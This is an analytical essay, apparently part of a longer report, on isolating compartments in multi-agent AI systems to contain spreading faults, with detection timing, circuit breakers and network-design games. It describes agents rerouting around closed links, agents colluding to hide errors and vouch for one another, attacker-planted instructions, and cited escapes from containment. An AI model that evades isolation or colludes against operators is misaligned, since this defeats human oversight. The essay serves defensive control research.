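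Forecasts gave a much higher correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters typically have correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. A formula in *The Universe of Universes* (2026) converts such figures into an effective number of independent models, where N is the actual number and ρ the average correlation:

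N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

At a correlation of 0.77, three models count as about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of models would count as more than 1.3. If three of the firm's teams used these models and agreed on a forecast, the firm would have little more evidence than from one team. The result is less extreme for models that interpret images. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that 17 of them, from eight families, were worth between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters.

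### How far mixing models helps

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how much error models still share when they differ more. They compared all 703 pairs of 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they took the cases where at least one model was wrong, counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, and corrected for chance. A score of zero means no more agreement than chance, and one is the maximum.

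The study measured diversity by running the models' answers to unrelated, open-ended prompts through a compression program, which saves more space when two texts share patterns. The average score for shared errors was 0.167 among the least diverse pairs and about half that, 0.086, among the most diverse, so even the most diverse pairs shared some errors. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict shared errors, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two extremes. The study did not test whether a system built from the most diverse models would fail less often.

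Company and family names are not a reliable guide to which models will make similar mistakes, either. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that, in fact-checking, the errors of a Google Gemma model and a larger Alibaba Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. The firm would learn more by comparing candidate models' mistakes on its own tasks.

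Imperfect variety can still be worth having. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a classic 1986 experiment in which programmers worked separately from one specification, yet their programs tended to fail on the same inputs. In the new study, coding agents wrote 48 programs, using various models and three programming languages. Out of a million test inputs, 429 caused at least two programs to fail, compared with about 115 if the failures had been independent. Many of the programs contained the same geometry mistake.

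Yet when the researchers grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, while the worst group of three failed on only 419. Voting corrected for faults found in only one program, but not for those that several shared.

On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of the 15 models did worse than the best single model, with 84.3% correct against 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

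Different models also give little protection if they all rely on the same information. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) measure the resilience of a group of reviewers by the smallest number of faults that could reach enough of them to approve an action. For example, if two of three reviewers must agree, a single fault in a source they all read is enough, even if they are different models. It takes two faults when each reviewer reads a separate source, even if all three are copies of one model. This count leaves out flaws in the shared model, which could still mislead every copy.

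The count also depends on the map. Suppose two reviewers must agree, and each uses a different interface to look up the facts. On the map, it takes two faults to mislead them both, but if both interfaces draw on the same database, one fault is enough. He and Yu prove that adding a shared cause to the map can never raise the number of faults needed, so an operator with an incomplete map will tend to overestimate how well the system can withstand faults.

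Giving the firm's teams different models and different sources would also make failures more frequent. In the ten-compartment example, at least one compartment fails in 40% of trials when faults are independent, compared with 5% when there is one shared cause. The operator would have to deal with trouble eight times as often, but usually in only one or two compartments, and isolation can still protect the rest.

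## Finding the affected compartment and cutting it off in time

Even with a complete map, an operator has to find the affected compartment and close its links before the fault spreads beyond it. Premise 4 is that this is possible. Closing the links is quick, but noticing a fault and working out where it started can take much longer, and the fault can spread in the meantime.

### The procedure

Sequential isolation has seven steps:

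1. Detect that something is wrong.
2. Locate the compartment where the fault is.
3. Cut that compartment's links to the rest of the network.
4. Check its neighbours for anything that crossed before the cut.
5. Decide whether to cut again, and where.
6. Clean the isolated compartments, including their stored memory and files.
7. Reconnect them.

Suppose a checker in the firm notices an impossible market figure in a report. The operator traces the figure to the data team, isolates that team, and checks everything it recently sent to the writing and client teams. If either has used the figure, the operator isolates that team too and checks its other neighbour.

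*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, points out that an intervention meant to prevent harm has to come before the harm is irreversible. If the client team has already sent the report to a customer, cutting off compartments inside the firm will not bring it back.

### How much delay is too much

Suppose harmful messages leave a compartment independently of one another, at an average rate of r per minute, and the operator closes its links after D minutes. The chance that nothing harmful has left by then is

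exp(−rD)

If r is 0.02, or one crossing every 50 minutes on average, this chance is 99% after 35 seconds and 30% after an hour.

Both delays match parts of OpenAI's safeguards for its own research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of deciding to intervene. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room, and the job's next request to run the model fails. The 35-second maximum comes from a cache in the step that checks whether a job has permission to run. The system stops whole jobs instead of closing links between agents, but it shows how fast the final step can be.

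The 35 seconds does not include detection or the decision to act, for which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives targets. In August 2026, the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system picking up worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. An hour could therefore pass before the 35 seconds began. 凤凰网 reports that the monitoring system can also pause a job itself when the risk is high enough, which would avoid the wait for staff.

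Even the hour doesn't include any time before the monitors notice something. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of how harmful instructions spread among AI assistants, notes that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 operated there for days before being detected. At a rate of 0.02 crossings a minute, a compartment would have essentially no chance of containing a fault for even one day.

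The rate also tends to rise during the delay, because each newly affected agent can pass the fault on too. In the firm, a wrong figure that starts with an ordinary data agent can't leave through the ring until it reaches one of the team's two bridges. The rate roughly doubles when the figure reaches the other bridge. If all ten agents can also write to a folder that other teams read, every newly affected agent adds to the rate.

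The table compares a constant rate with a rising one. In the rising case, each affected agent causes 0.02 crossings a minute, and the number of affected agents doubles every 20 minutes, from one to eight over an hour.

| Delay before the cut | Chance that nothing has left, constant rate | Chance that nothing has left, rising rate |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 99% | 99% |
| 10 minutes | 82% | 79% |
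| 30 minutes | 55% | 35% |
| 1 hour | 30% | 2% |

The product rD is also the average number of harmful crossings before the cut. In a network with many compartments, it equals R*, the reproduction number for compartments. At a constant rate of 0.02 per minute, an operator who takes half an hour to isolate each compartment keeps R* at 0.6 and would have to isolate 2.5 compartments on average. If each takes an hour, R* is 1.2, and the fault may spread faster than the operator can isolate compartments.

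Having fewer outside links lowers r, the rate of crossings per minute, and so gives the operator more time. When r is 0.02, the chance that nothing has left stays at or above 90% for just over five minutes. Keeping it there for an hour would require an r of about 0.0018, or one crossing every nine and a half hours on average.

A halt has to be reliable as well as fast. The automatic stop failed when an OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September 2026, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Control Room is designed so that if it breaks down or someone tampers with it, the jobs it covers can't run the model until it is working again. The drawback is that a fault in the halt system can also stop healthy work.

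### Working out where the fault is

Agents often fail without a visible error. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that a wrong decision at step 7 of a task may become apparent only when later steps fail, and that even frontier models are poor at identifying the step where a failure began.

Identifying the agent responsible for a failure is easier than identifying the step where it went wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a prediction can pick the wrong step and still pick the right agent, because an agent may act several times. The best method also differed between the two tasks in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). Language models were best at identifying the agent when they read the whole conversation at once, but better at finding the step when they went through it piece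 by piece.

The operator's task is easier still in one respect, since naming any agent in the right team is enough to choose the first cut. But the operator must also identify the right step, because everything that follows depends on it. If the operator thinks the figure went wrong at noon when it went wrong at ten, the check of the neighbours will miss two hours of messages.

Assigning blame for a failure can also miss where it started. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a test of methods for attributing failures, assigns responsibility to the point where the system could no longer recover. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent fails to check it properly, the failure is attributed to the second. This rule is sensible for improving the system but bad for deciding which compartment to cut off, since it would lead the firm to the checking team instead of the data team.

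Another approach is to look for affected agents while the system is running. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a program that draws a graph of who has said what to whom after each round of conversation. A neural network, trained on conversations with known attackers, uses each agent's messages and those of its contacts to estimate whether the agent is affected. The program then closes the outgoing links of the agents it flags, so they can receive messages but not send them.

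In teams whose agents had different roles, the program identified attackers with more than 80% accuracy. In a test that planted false memories, accuracy was above 75% in most results. The researchers trained the program on groups of eight agents, but it also worked in much larger ones. In a group of 65, about 51% of agents were behaving wrongly after three rounds without the program, compared with 12% with it.

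However, when attackers exploited tools in groups running Claude 3.5 Haiku, more agents misbehaved with the program than without it in all four network shapes the researchers tested. The study's models are now old. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents will already be compromised by the time the program finds an attacker.

If a detector is only 80% accurate, a single flag is not enough to justify action. Suppose it correctly classifies 80% of affected agents and 80% of healthy ones, and its errors are independent. If one of the firm's 40 agents is affected, the detector will flag about eight healthy agents on average, so around nine in ten flags will be false. An operator who isolated every team with a flagged agent would usually isolate the whole firm.

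Counting flags by team works much better once a fault has spread. If all ten data agents are affected, the detector flags eight of them on average, compared with two in a healthy team. A rule that isolates any team with at least five flags would then isolate the data team 99% of the time and any given healthy team 3% of the time. But if only one data agent is affected, the same rule would isolate the data team 7% of the time. Compartments therefore make a fault easier to locate mainly after it has spread through its own compartment, when it is also most likely to have reached other compartments.

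Knowing how the agents are connected can also help identify the kind of failure. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models which of 14 kinds of failure appeared in records of multi-agent runs. They scored the models by macro-F1, which averages performance over the 14 kinds and penalises both missed failures and false reports. A perfect score is 1. Telling a small model the network's shape and the failures typical of that shape raised its score from 0.173 to 0.350. A stronger model improved only from 0.372 to 0.399, perhaps because it could already infer much of the structure from the messages.

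When the shape was unknown, the researchers' program recovered it from 94% of records of existing systems and from 77% of records designed to remove clues about the software. The diagnosis identifies the kind of failure, not the agent responsible. This still helps with containment, because closing links does nothing about an agent that withholds information or skips a check. But the best score was about 0.4, so the operator would often have to choose a response without a reliable diagnosis.

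### Three ways to start cutting

An operator who suspects the data team can start by isolating that team alone, isolating it together with the neighbouring writing and client teams, or separating all four teams at once. For the second option, the operator closes the links between the writing and client teams and the checking team, which protects only the checking team.

The table shows the largest number of agents the fault could reach through the ring if the operator made no further cut, assuming that the fault started in the data team and that there are no hidden links.

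| First cut | Links closed | Fault still in the data team | Fault also in the writing team | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected compartment | 2 | 10 agents | 40 agents | The other teams stay connected, but get no new figures |
| Around the neighbours | 2 | 30 agents | 30 agents | Figures still reach the writers, but nobody can check reports |
| Everything at once | 4 | 10 agents | 20 agents | No team can pass work to another |

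A false alarm disrupts the firm about twice as much under the third option. Before any cut, all 780 pairs of agents can reach each other, directly or through other agents. Isolating any one team disconnects 300 of these pairs, while separating all four teams disconnects 600.

The choice between the first two options depends on how likely the fault is to have already left the data team. Suppose it has not yet reached the checkers, and let p be the chance that it is still in the data team. Isolating the data team then exposes an average of 10p + 40(1 − p) agents, which is less than the 30 exposed by the wider boundary when p is above one third. At a constant rate of 0.02 crossings a minute, p falls to one third after about 55 minutes. An operator who responds within minutes should therefore isolate the data team first, but one who takes more than an hour would do slightly better to protect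 the checkers first.

Closing every link between teams exposes the fewest agents when the operator isn't sure where the fault is, and a brief closure may disrupt less work than it seems. Closing all four links for five minutes loses 20 link-minutes, while closing two links for an hour loses 120. The firm could stop all traffic between teams, locate the fault, and quickly reopen the links it doesn't need to keep closed. This works only if five minutes is long enough to find the fault and the agents can resume their tasks where they left off.

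### When a few agents do most of the spreading

The timing formula treats all faults alike, but some agents pass on far more than others. *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulated groups of 30 assistants whose users exchanged files. Across 12 runs with four models, each agent affected early on went on to affect an average of between 1.3 and 2.1 others. Over the runs as a whole, 53% of affected agents passed nothing on, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions.

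The 53% probably overstates how often a new fault would fail to spread, because it includes agents affected late in a run, when there was less time left and fewer unaffected agents to reach.

When some faults spread faster than others, a slow response contains more faults on average, but the fast-spreading ones are much harder to contain. Suppose half of all faults never leave their compartment and the other half cross at 0.04 a minute, which keeps the average rate at 0.02. The chance that a fault is still contained after an hour is then 55%, compared with 30% if every fault crossed at 0.02 a minute. But for the faults that can spread, the chance is only 9%. An operator who has contained several faults may therefore have been lucky, and finding the neighbouring compartments unharmed after a cut is weak evidence that the cut came in time.

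Operators could also use this pattern to decide in advance where to place controls. If an operator could block everything sent by the most prolific 20% of agents, the early reproduction number would fall from 1.3–2.1 to 0.4–0.65. Blocking a random 20% would leave it at about 1.0–1.7. These figures assume that the 69% share also applies early on, and that an agent protected from one source doesn't get the same fault from another, so the real benefit would be smaller.

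The operator can't know in advance exactly which agents will spread a fault the most, but can make a good guess, because the three largest spreaders in the simulations were each the most widely read agent in their run. In the firm, the most widely read agent might be a data agent that maintains a table everyone uses, even if it isn't one of the eight bridges. The operator should check that agent's output first and, if the fault has reached it, cut it off early. But widely read agents are also likely to be the ones whose work the firm would miss most.

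### Slowing traffic before deciding

A cut can be partial. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes automatic circuit breakers for large networks of agents, modelled on the mechanisms that pause trading in financial markets. Possible triggers include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, and agents creating new tools unusually fast.

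The response would have several levels. The lowest would limit how often particular agents or groups could act, or make each transaction more expensive. The highest would pause all non-essential activity across the network. After a halt, the system would refer the problem for analysis and resume full operation only once someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

The timing formula shows why the lower levels are useful. Suppose an automatic limit takes effect after one minute and stops 90% of harmful crossings, while staff spend the rest of an hour deciding whether to isolate the team. The chance that nothing harmful has left by the end of the hour is then 87%, compared with 30% without the limit. If the alarm is false, the limit has slowed the firm's work for an hour but not stopped it completely.

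A sudden burst of activity would trigger the breakers, but a wrong market figure can travel in the data team's ordinary messages without increasing traffic. Rate limits also delay correct messages, and they may not stop a wrong figure that needs only one message to get through. Tomašev and colleagues propose the breakers but don't test them.

They add that stopping an agent requires tracking the work it has delegated. If a data agent has asked a writing agent to finish a calculation, closing the data team's links won't stop that calculation. The operator needs a list of tasks that have crossed the boundary as well as a list of links.

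### What power engineers do differently

When a whole power grid is in danger, engineers sometimes use deliberate islanding to keep part of it running. They open selected lines to split the grid into islands, each with roughly as much generation as demand. They can choose the boundaries beforehand and have automatic equipment open the lines, since a failing grid may collapse in seconds.

In February 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania disconnected their power lines to Russia and Belarus to leave the Russian-controlled grid, not to contain a fault. They ran their grids as an island for about a day and then joined the continental European system. They had spent years preparing and knew exactly which lines they would disconnect.

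An unplanned separation can go much worse. On 4 November 2006, overloaded lines shut down one after another across continental Europe and split the grid into three areas. Nobody had chosen the boundaries to match supply with demand, and the western area was short of power. More than 15 million households lost electricity before operators reconnected the three areas about 40 minutes later.

The firm can prepare in the same way. It can decide in advance which links to close, practise closing them, and check that each team has what it needs to work alone, such as a second source of figures for the writers.

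Detection is much harder to copy. A grid's frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, and instruments throughout the grid can measure this almost immediately. The firm has no comparable measurement for detecting a wrong market figure. Engineers also have a clear test for when to reconnect a line, because they can compare the frequency, voltage and timing of the current on both sides. There is no such test for agents that exchange text, and they may react to being cut off in ways that a power line can't.

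### Why reconnection is risky

An isolated compartment can look healthy and still have the fault, because stored information outlasts the exchange it came from. A data agent might give correct answers for days, then retrieve an old note and reuse the wrong figure in it.

Resetting the agents' memories may not solve this, because a file still in circulation can affect them again, as *Share-Borne AI Virus* found. In one simulated run, a single file kept affecting new readers for 41 time steps and accounted for 22 of the 30 affected agents. The firm therefore has to find and correct every file that contains the wrong figure, including copies held by other teams, before it lets the cleaned agents read them.

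A fault can persist through a quiet period. In the same simulations, some chains of transmission stalled for more than 20 time steps and then resumed because the files were still available. If the firm had been watching one of those chains and reconnected after ten quiet steps, it would have let the fault out again.

Restoring the whole compartment from a backup is more thorough, since it can replace memory and files together. But the operator again needs to know when the fault began, because the backup has to predate the fault to avoid bringing the wrong figure back, and going back further than necessary throws away good work. Restoring the compartment also leaves copies of the wrong figure outside it untouched.

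The firm can limit the damage from a mistake by reconnecting the data team gradually. It could first let the team receive messages but not send any. It could then reopen the link to the writing team through a gateway that checks every outgoing figure against another source, and reopen the link to the client team last. If the fault reappears, the operator has only one open route to close and a short list of messages to check. The slower the firm reopens the links, the longer its other agents have to work without the data team.

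## Agents that cooperate, reroute and respond to being cut off

Unlike a power line, an agent may respond when an engineer disconnects it. The argument's fifth premise is that these responses don't defeat the division. Whether this holds depends on what the agents do after a cut, so it helps to distinguish four kinds of node.

A passive agent does nothing when its connections are cut. An adaptive agent works around the cut to finish its task. An adversarial agent works around it to cause harm, and may have planned for it. Cooperative agents act together, and may either help the operator by reporting faults and accepting isolation or help one another escape it. These terms describe behaviour, not kinds of software, so an adaptive agent can become adversarial if it reads a file containing instructions planted by an attacker.

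### A team cut off in mid-task

Suppose the firm's data team has sent the writers half the figures for a report due at five o'clock. At three, the operator suspects that a figure is wrong and closes the team's two outside links.

If the data agents are passive, the remaining figures wait in a queue. The report is late, but nothing else happens until the operator reopens the links.

If the agents are adaptive, they keep trying to deliver the figures by five, as instructed. One finds that its messages to the writing team fail, so it saves the figures in the shared templates folder. Another sends them to a manager to forward. Either workaround could let the wrong figure out again within minutes. Neither agent knows why the link closed, and both are doing what a conscientious employee would do if email stopped working.

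An agent under an attacker's control might use the same folder, but it would choose what to put there and who was likely to read it. It might also do nothing. If it then passes every check for a day, the operator may reconnect the team and restore the attacker's links.

Agents that cooperate with the operator would stop work on the report, list the figures they had already sent, and tell the operator about any request to find a way around the closure. If they worked together against the operator instead, they could agree on an innocent explanation for the wrong figure, delete the draft that contradicts it, and vouch for the agent responsible.

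At first, the operator may not be able to tell whether a new file in the templates folder came from a helpful agent or a hostile one. Blocking the data team's access to the folder works in either case.

### Detours

Research on human travel shows how working around a problem can spread it. Meloni, Perra and colleagues (2011), in *Modeling human mobility responses to the large-scale spreading of infectious diseases*, simulated three million people living in 3,000 places. People normally took the shortest route to their destination and returned the same way. The researchers then let people respond to an epidemic by cancelling trips to places with many cases, or by travelling around affected places even if this made the journey longer.

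Cancelling trips reduced the number of places with outbreaks. Detours reduced it only when the disease could barely spread between places. When people travelled more often, detours sharply increased the number of affected places, probably because the longer routes took infected travellers through places they would not otherwise have visited. The same increase appeared in simulations based on real travel data.

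Neither response changed the amount of travel at which a large outbreak became possible, because people reacted to the number of cases, and there were too few at the start of an outbreak to prompt a reaction.

Travellers in the model were avoiding the disease, whereas the firm's agents would be avoiding a closed link and might carry the fault with them. Longer routes have a similar effect in both cases, though. If the operator closes only the link between the data and writing teams, agents can still send figures around the ring through the client and checking teams. The figures then cross three boundaries instead of one, and two more teams handle raw figures they don't need.

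The operator can estimate when such a closure backfires. Let b be the share of traffic between teams that the closed link carried, s the fraction of blocked messages that get through another way, and L the number of boundaries each detour crosses. Compared with the traffic before the closure, the number of crossings is

1 − b + b × s × L

Closing the link increases the total number of crossings whenever s × L is above one, where s is the share of blocked messages that find the detour and L is the number of crossings each of them then makes. In the ring, L is three, so the operator would have done better to leave the link open if more than a third of the blocked messages found the detour. If the link carries a quarter of the traffic and half of its messages find the detour, closing it raises total crossings by 12.5%.

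Closing both of the data team's links removes every detour on the ring, which is a reason to isolate a team completely or not at all. Limiting how fast agents can send messages may cause the same problem as closing only one link, because an agent that waits too long for a reply may try another route.

The firm can also remove the reason for the detour. If it closes the links but keeps the five o'clock deadline, the data agents can complete their task only by getting around the closure. The operator should suspend the task when the links are closed, and tell the writers to use their second source of figures or deliver the report late.

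### Healthy agents that find new partners

The agents outside the isolated compartment also adapt. In *Epidemic dynamics on an adaptive network* (2006), Gross, Dommar D'Lima and Blasius modelled a population in which healthy people replace their infected contacts with healthy ones. The review *Adaptive Dynamical Networks* (2023) calls this model the first and perhaps simplest of a class of similar models.

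In each time step, an infected node infects each healthy neighbour with probability p. Infected nodes recover with probability r and can then catch the disease again. A healthy node also drops each link to an infected node with probability w and replaces it with a link to a random healthy node.

An infected node therefore loses links for as long as it is ill, and has fewer chances to infect others. If nodes have k links on average, a new disease can invade only when p is above

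p* = w / (k × (1 − exp(−w/r)))

Gross and colleagues used networks of 100,000 nodes with an average of 20 links each, and set r to 0.002. Without rewiring, a disease could invade if p was above 0.0001. When w is 0.3, the formula gives a threshold of 0.015, 150 times as high.

But the links that infected nodes lose go to healthy ones. The healthy part of the network becomes denser and develops a few heavily linked hubs, so a disease that gets into it spreads easily. With w at 0.3, an established epidemic could persist with p at only 0.008, about half the level a new disease would need to invade. Rewiring still helped overall, because it also raised the p that an established epidemic needed to persist, but it helped much more against a disease that was still rare.

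Agents could rebuild the firm's network in a similar way. After the operator isolates the data team, only two links remain between the other three teams. If each of the 30 agents in those teams makes one new contact in another healthy team, to replace the help it used to get directly or indirectly from the data team, the number of links between the healthy teams rises from two to 32. If the wrong figure had already reached one writer, the operator's next cut would have to close far more links, and the new ones would not be on the map.

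The model may also overstate the agents' abilities, because it assumes that healthy nodes can always identify infected neighbours. An agent that judges its colleagues by their recent messages will sometimes drop a healthy contact or keep an affected one. If the infrastructure prevents agents from opening links between teams without the operator's approval, neither mistake can merge the compartments into a single network.

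### An attacker who sees the design first

Faults and detours don't choose their targets, but an attacker can study the network and strike where it will do the most damage. Economists model this as a game in which the designer moves first. Cerdeiro, Dziubiński and Goyal (2017), in *Individual Security, Contagion, and Network Design*, give it three steps:

1. The designer decides which nodes to link.
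2. Each node decides whether to buy protection at a price c.
3. The attacker, who has seen all of this, infects one node at no cost.

Protected nodes cannot be infected. An infection that lands on an unprotected node removes that node and every other node it can reach without passing through a protected one. A connected group of nodes is worth more than the same nodes would be separately. In one common version, x connected nodes are worth x², so doubling the size of a group quadruples its value.

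The researchers first consider a designer who also chooses which nodes to protect. The table applies their rules to 40 agents.

| Design | Agents protected | Agents lost to the attack | Value left, before paying for protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All connected | 40 | none | 1,600 |
| Star (one hub linked to everyone) | the hub | 1 | 1,521 |
| Two separate groups of 20 | none | 20 | 400 |
| Four separate teams of ten | none | 10 | 300 |
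| All connected | none | 40 | 0 |

Protecting every agent is best if protection costs less than about 2 per agent. Between about 2 and 1,121, the star with a protected hub is best. Above 1,121, the designer should split the network and leave every agent unprotected, but two groups are better than the firm's four teams.

The case against compartments depends heavily on how much the firm gains from keeping agents connected. Four separate teams always keep 30 agents, while the star keeps 39 if the hub withstands the attack and none if it doesn't. If each surviving agent is worth the same however many others it can reach, the star is better only if the hub fails in fewer than 23% of attacks. If a group's value is instead the square of its size, the star beats two separate groups of 20 even if the hub fails in 70% of attacks.

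Goyal and Vigier (2014), in *Attack, defence and contagion in networks*, study defences that can fail. Each side has a fixed budget of units to place on nodes. If the designer has d units on a node and the attacker sends a units against it, the attack succeeds with probability

a^γ / (a^γ + d^γ)

where γ determines how much an advantage in units matters. The loser's units disappear, and a winning attacker can move on to neighbouring nodes.

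*Conflict and Networks*, a survey by Dziubiński, Goyal and Vigier (2015), illustrates the game with 12 nodes and four units each for the defender and the attacker. In a star with all four defence units on the hub, the attacker captures four undefended outer nodes and then attacks the hub from them. The hub survives half the time, leaving eight nodes. The other design is two linked hubs, each with two defence units and five outer nodes. The attacker captures two outer nodes around each hub and then attacks both hubs. If only one hub falls, the units that won there can attack the other. The attacker captures everything half the time, as in the star, but eight nodes survive only a quarter of the time and four nodes survive the remaining quarter. If a network's value is the square of its number of surviving nodes, the star is worth 32 on average and the two hubs 20.

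Goyal and Vigier prove a general version of this result for large connected networks. If the attacker's budget is a whole multiple of the designer's, a star with all the defence on its hub is the best design, or very nearly so, for any value of γ. A working version of the article, *Attack, Defense and Contagion in Networks*, also identifies conditions in which several hubs or separate components are better.

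The best design depends on the kind of attack as much as on the budgets. Dziubiński and colleagues compare this game with one in which an attack removes nodes but doesn't spread. A designer who can't defend any nodes should add more links if the damage doesn't spread, so that the surviving nodes are more likely to stay connected, but should split the network into separate parts if it does. The two models therefore imply opposite designs for a firm worried about both broken connections and spreading faults.

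The compartment proposal lets the designer act after an attack, which neither game allows. The firm can keep its four teams connected and separate them only when something goes wrong. If it isolates the affected team in time, the 30 other agents stay connected and are worth 900 under the squared rule. Two groups kept permanently apart would be worth only 400 after an attack. Even if a late cut saves nothing, the firm does better by waiting to cut, as long as it isolates the team in time in more than 44% of attacks. At the earlier rate of 0.02 harmful crossings a minute, the firm would have to isolate the team within about 40 minutes to achieve this.

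### When agents choose their own protection

A single firm can decide how to protect all its agents, but in a network that spans several firms, each firm may decide for itself. Cerdeiro and colleagues show that this can lead to too little or too much protection. They assume that every surviving node gets an equal share of its group's value and pays for its own protection.

In the 40-agent star, protecting the hub is worth up to 1,121 to the group, but the hub's own share of that is only 39. If protection costs 100, the hub won't buy it, and the attacker can bring down the whole network. A gateway that one firm runs for the benefit of many has the same problem unless the others help pay for it.

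When protection costs little, each agent may buy it mainly so that the attacker picks someone else. At a cost of 30 each, all 40 agents buying protection can be stable, because any agent that stopped would become the target. The network is then worth 400 after costs, but it would be worth 1,491 if only the hub were protected. To avoid this waste, the designer has to disconnect part of the network in advance and accept that the attacker will destroy some of it.

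These results assume that the agents weigh costs and benefits for themselves, which may not be true of agents that just follow instructions. But the companies that deploy the agents do face these costs and benefits.

### A hub that only pretends to be safe

An attacker may already control the agent that everyone relies on. *Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* (Janus, Skomra and Dziubiński, 2018) extends the game to include nodes that secretly work for the attacker and only pretend to use their protection. The designer knows how many of these nodes there are but not which ones, and plans for the worst case.

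A star with a single hub would now be dangerous, because the hub might be the insider. When the designer also assigns the protection, the best design is either a set of equal, unprotected components or a network called a generalised star, which has a protected core in place of the single hub.

A network of 40 agents could have a core of four protected hubs, all linked to one another, with nine ordinary agents attached to each. If one hub is an insider, the attack removes that hub and its nine agents but stops at the other three. Thirty agents stay connected, the same number as when the firm successfully isolates one of its teams.

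The design amounts to four compartments, each with a gateway. The original star did not need compartments because its hub was completely trustworthy. When a hub might be bad, dividing the network limits how many agents any one hub can bring down. This is probably the best support for compartments in the design games, but it still depends on the other three gateways stopping everything harmful.

### Agents that help with containment

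Agents can help the operator contain faults by reporting them. At 0.02 crossings a minute, a report that lets the operator isolate a team within five minutes instead of an hour raises the chance of containing the fault from 30% to 90%. The affected agents can also list the tasks they have passed to other teams, so the operator doesn't have to reconstruct that list from records.

An agent's reports are only as reliable as the agent itself. A data agent that has copied the wrong figure without noticing has no reason to report it. An agent under an attacker's control can make a false report that leads the operator to do damage by responding to it. If one report is enough to isolate a team, an attacker who controls a single agent can shut down the data team at the busiest time of the week.

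Each team in the ring has only two outside contacts, one in each neighbouring team. If the firm required reports from two teams before isolating a third, both contacts would have to notice the problem. If each has an independent 5% chance of noticing it on a given day, the chance that both notice it that day is one in 400. The firm would do better to let a single report trigger a brief slowdown while it looks for other evidence, and to isolate the team only if it can confirm the report.

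### Cells that protect their members

Secret organisations, by contrast, divide themselves to protect the group from people trying to contain it. Dziubiński and colleagues describe a model by Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008) in which members of a criminal organisation are tempted to stop cooperating. A member who knows another's identity or holds incriminating evidence can punish that person for defecting. But if the police catch someone who holds such information, they also find the person it concerns.

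The police first decide how closely to investigate each member, and the organisation then decides who should hold information about whom. If the chance of being caught is similar for everyone and doesn't depend on how much a member cooperates, the organisation does best with either no shared information or cells of two. One partner is enough to enforce cooperation, and further contacts only add risk.

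If the police have a 10% chance of catching each member directly, a member of a two-person cell has a 19% chance of being exposed, either directly or through the partner. In a group of ten who all hold information about one another, each member's chance is 65%. Dividing the group into cells protects its members as compartments protect the firm, by limiting how far one failure can spread.

If active members are easier to catch, the best organisation may instead have one person who holds information about everyone but takes no part in the crimes. An operator who looks only for misbehaving agents could likewise miss one that coordinates the others but does nothing suspicious itself.

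*The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks* (Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers, 2009) examines which networks best balance secrecy with the ability to share information. Networks resembling cells were best when a member's risk of exposure depended on their position in the flow of information. When every member was equally likely to be exposed, the best network was either a star or one linking every member to every other, depending on how easily outsiders could detect communication.

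Criminals fear arrest and prison, so their incentives don't transfer directly to AI agents, but the effect of having few contacts outside the group does. If several data agents in the ring worked together to hide a wrong figure, only two agents outside their team would deal directly with the team. In the random network with the same number of links, a typical group of ten has about 71 outside links. If the agent at the end of each outside link independently had a 5% chance of noticing something wrong, at least one would notice about 10% of the time in the ring and 97% of the time in the random network.

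Isolating the team then removes even those two witnesses. The team can no longer reach the rest of the firm, but it can keep working with the tools and files it still has, and only the operator's monitoring can reveal what it is doing. Compartments make that monitoring easier, because two links are much simpler to record and inspect than 71. Whether compartments make the team easier or harder to catch depends on whether the operator inspects those links.

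### Can diverse agents keep a secret?

Eric Drexler, a researcher known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks collusion is harder than this suggests. In *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), Drexler disputes the common assumption that several highly capable AI systems would inevitably act as one. Drexler argues that deceptive collusion is fragile because one participant can expose it. Developers can make it more fragile by using many systems with different knowledge, abilities and roles, restricting communication between them, and rewarding those that reveal another's deception.

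Suppose each agent that knows about a plot has a 10% chance of reporting it, and the agents decide independently. A plot that involves all 40 agents then stays secret only 1.5% of the time, while a plot within one team of ten stays secret 35% of the time. Compartments therefore make it harder to organise a plot across the whole firm, but they also allow a small group to act with fewer potential informants.

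If all the agents always make the same decision, a plot stays secret 90% of the time, whether it involves ten agents or 40. One reply to Drexler is that real AI systems may be closer to this case, since even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. These shared mistakes make it risky to assume that agents would decide independently whether to collude, though they don't prove that the agents share a willingness to do so. Copies of the same model may also be able to coordinate without exchanging messages, because each can predict what the others will do.

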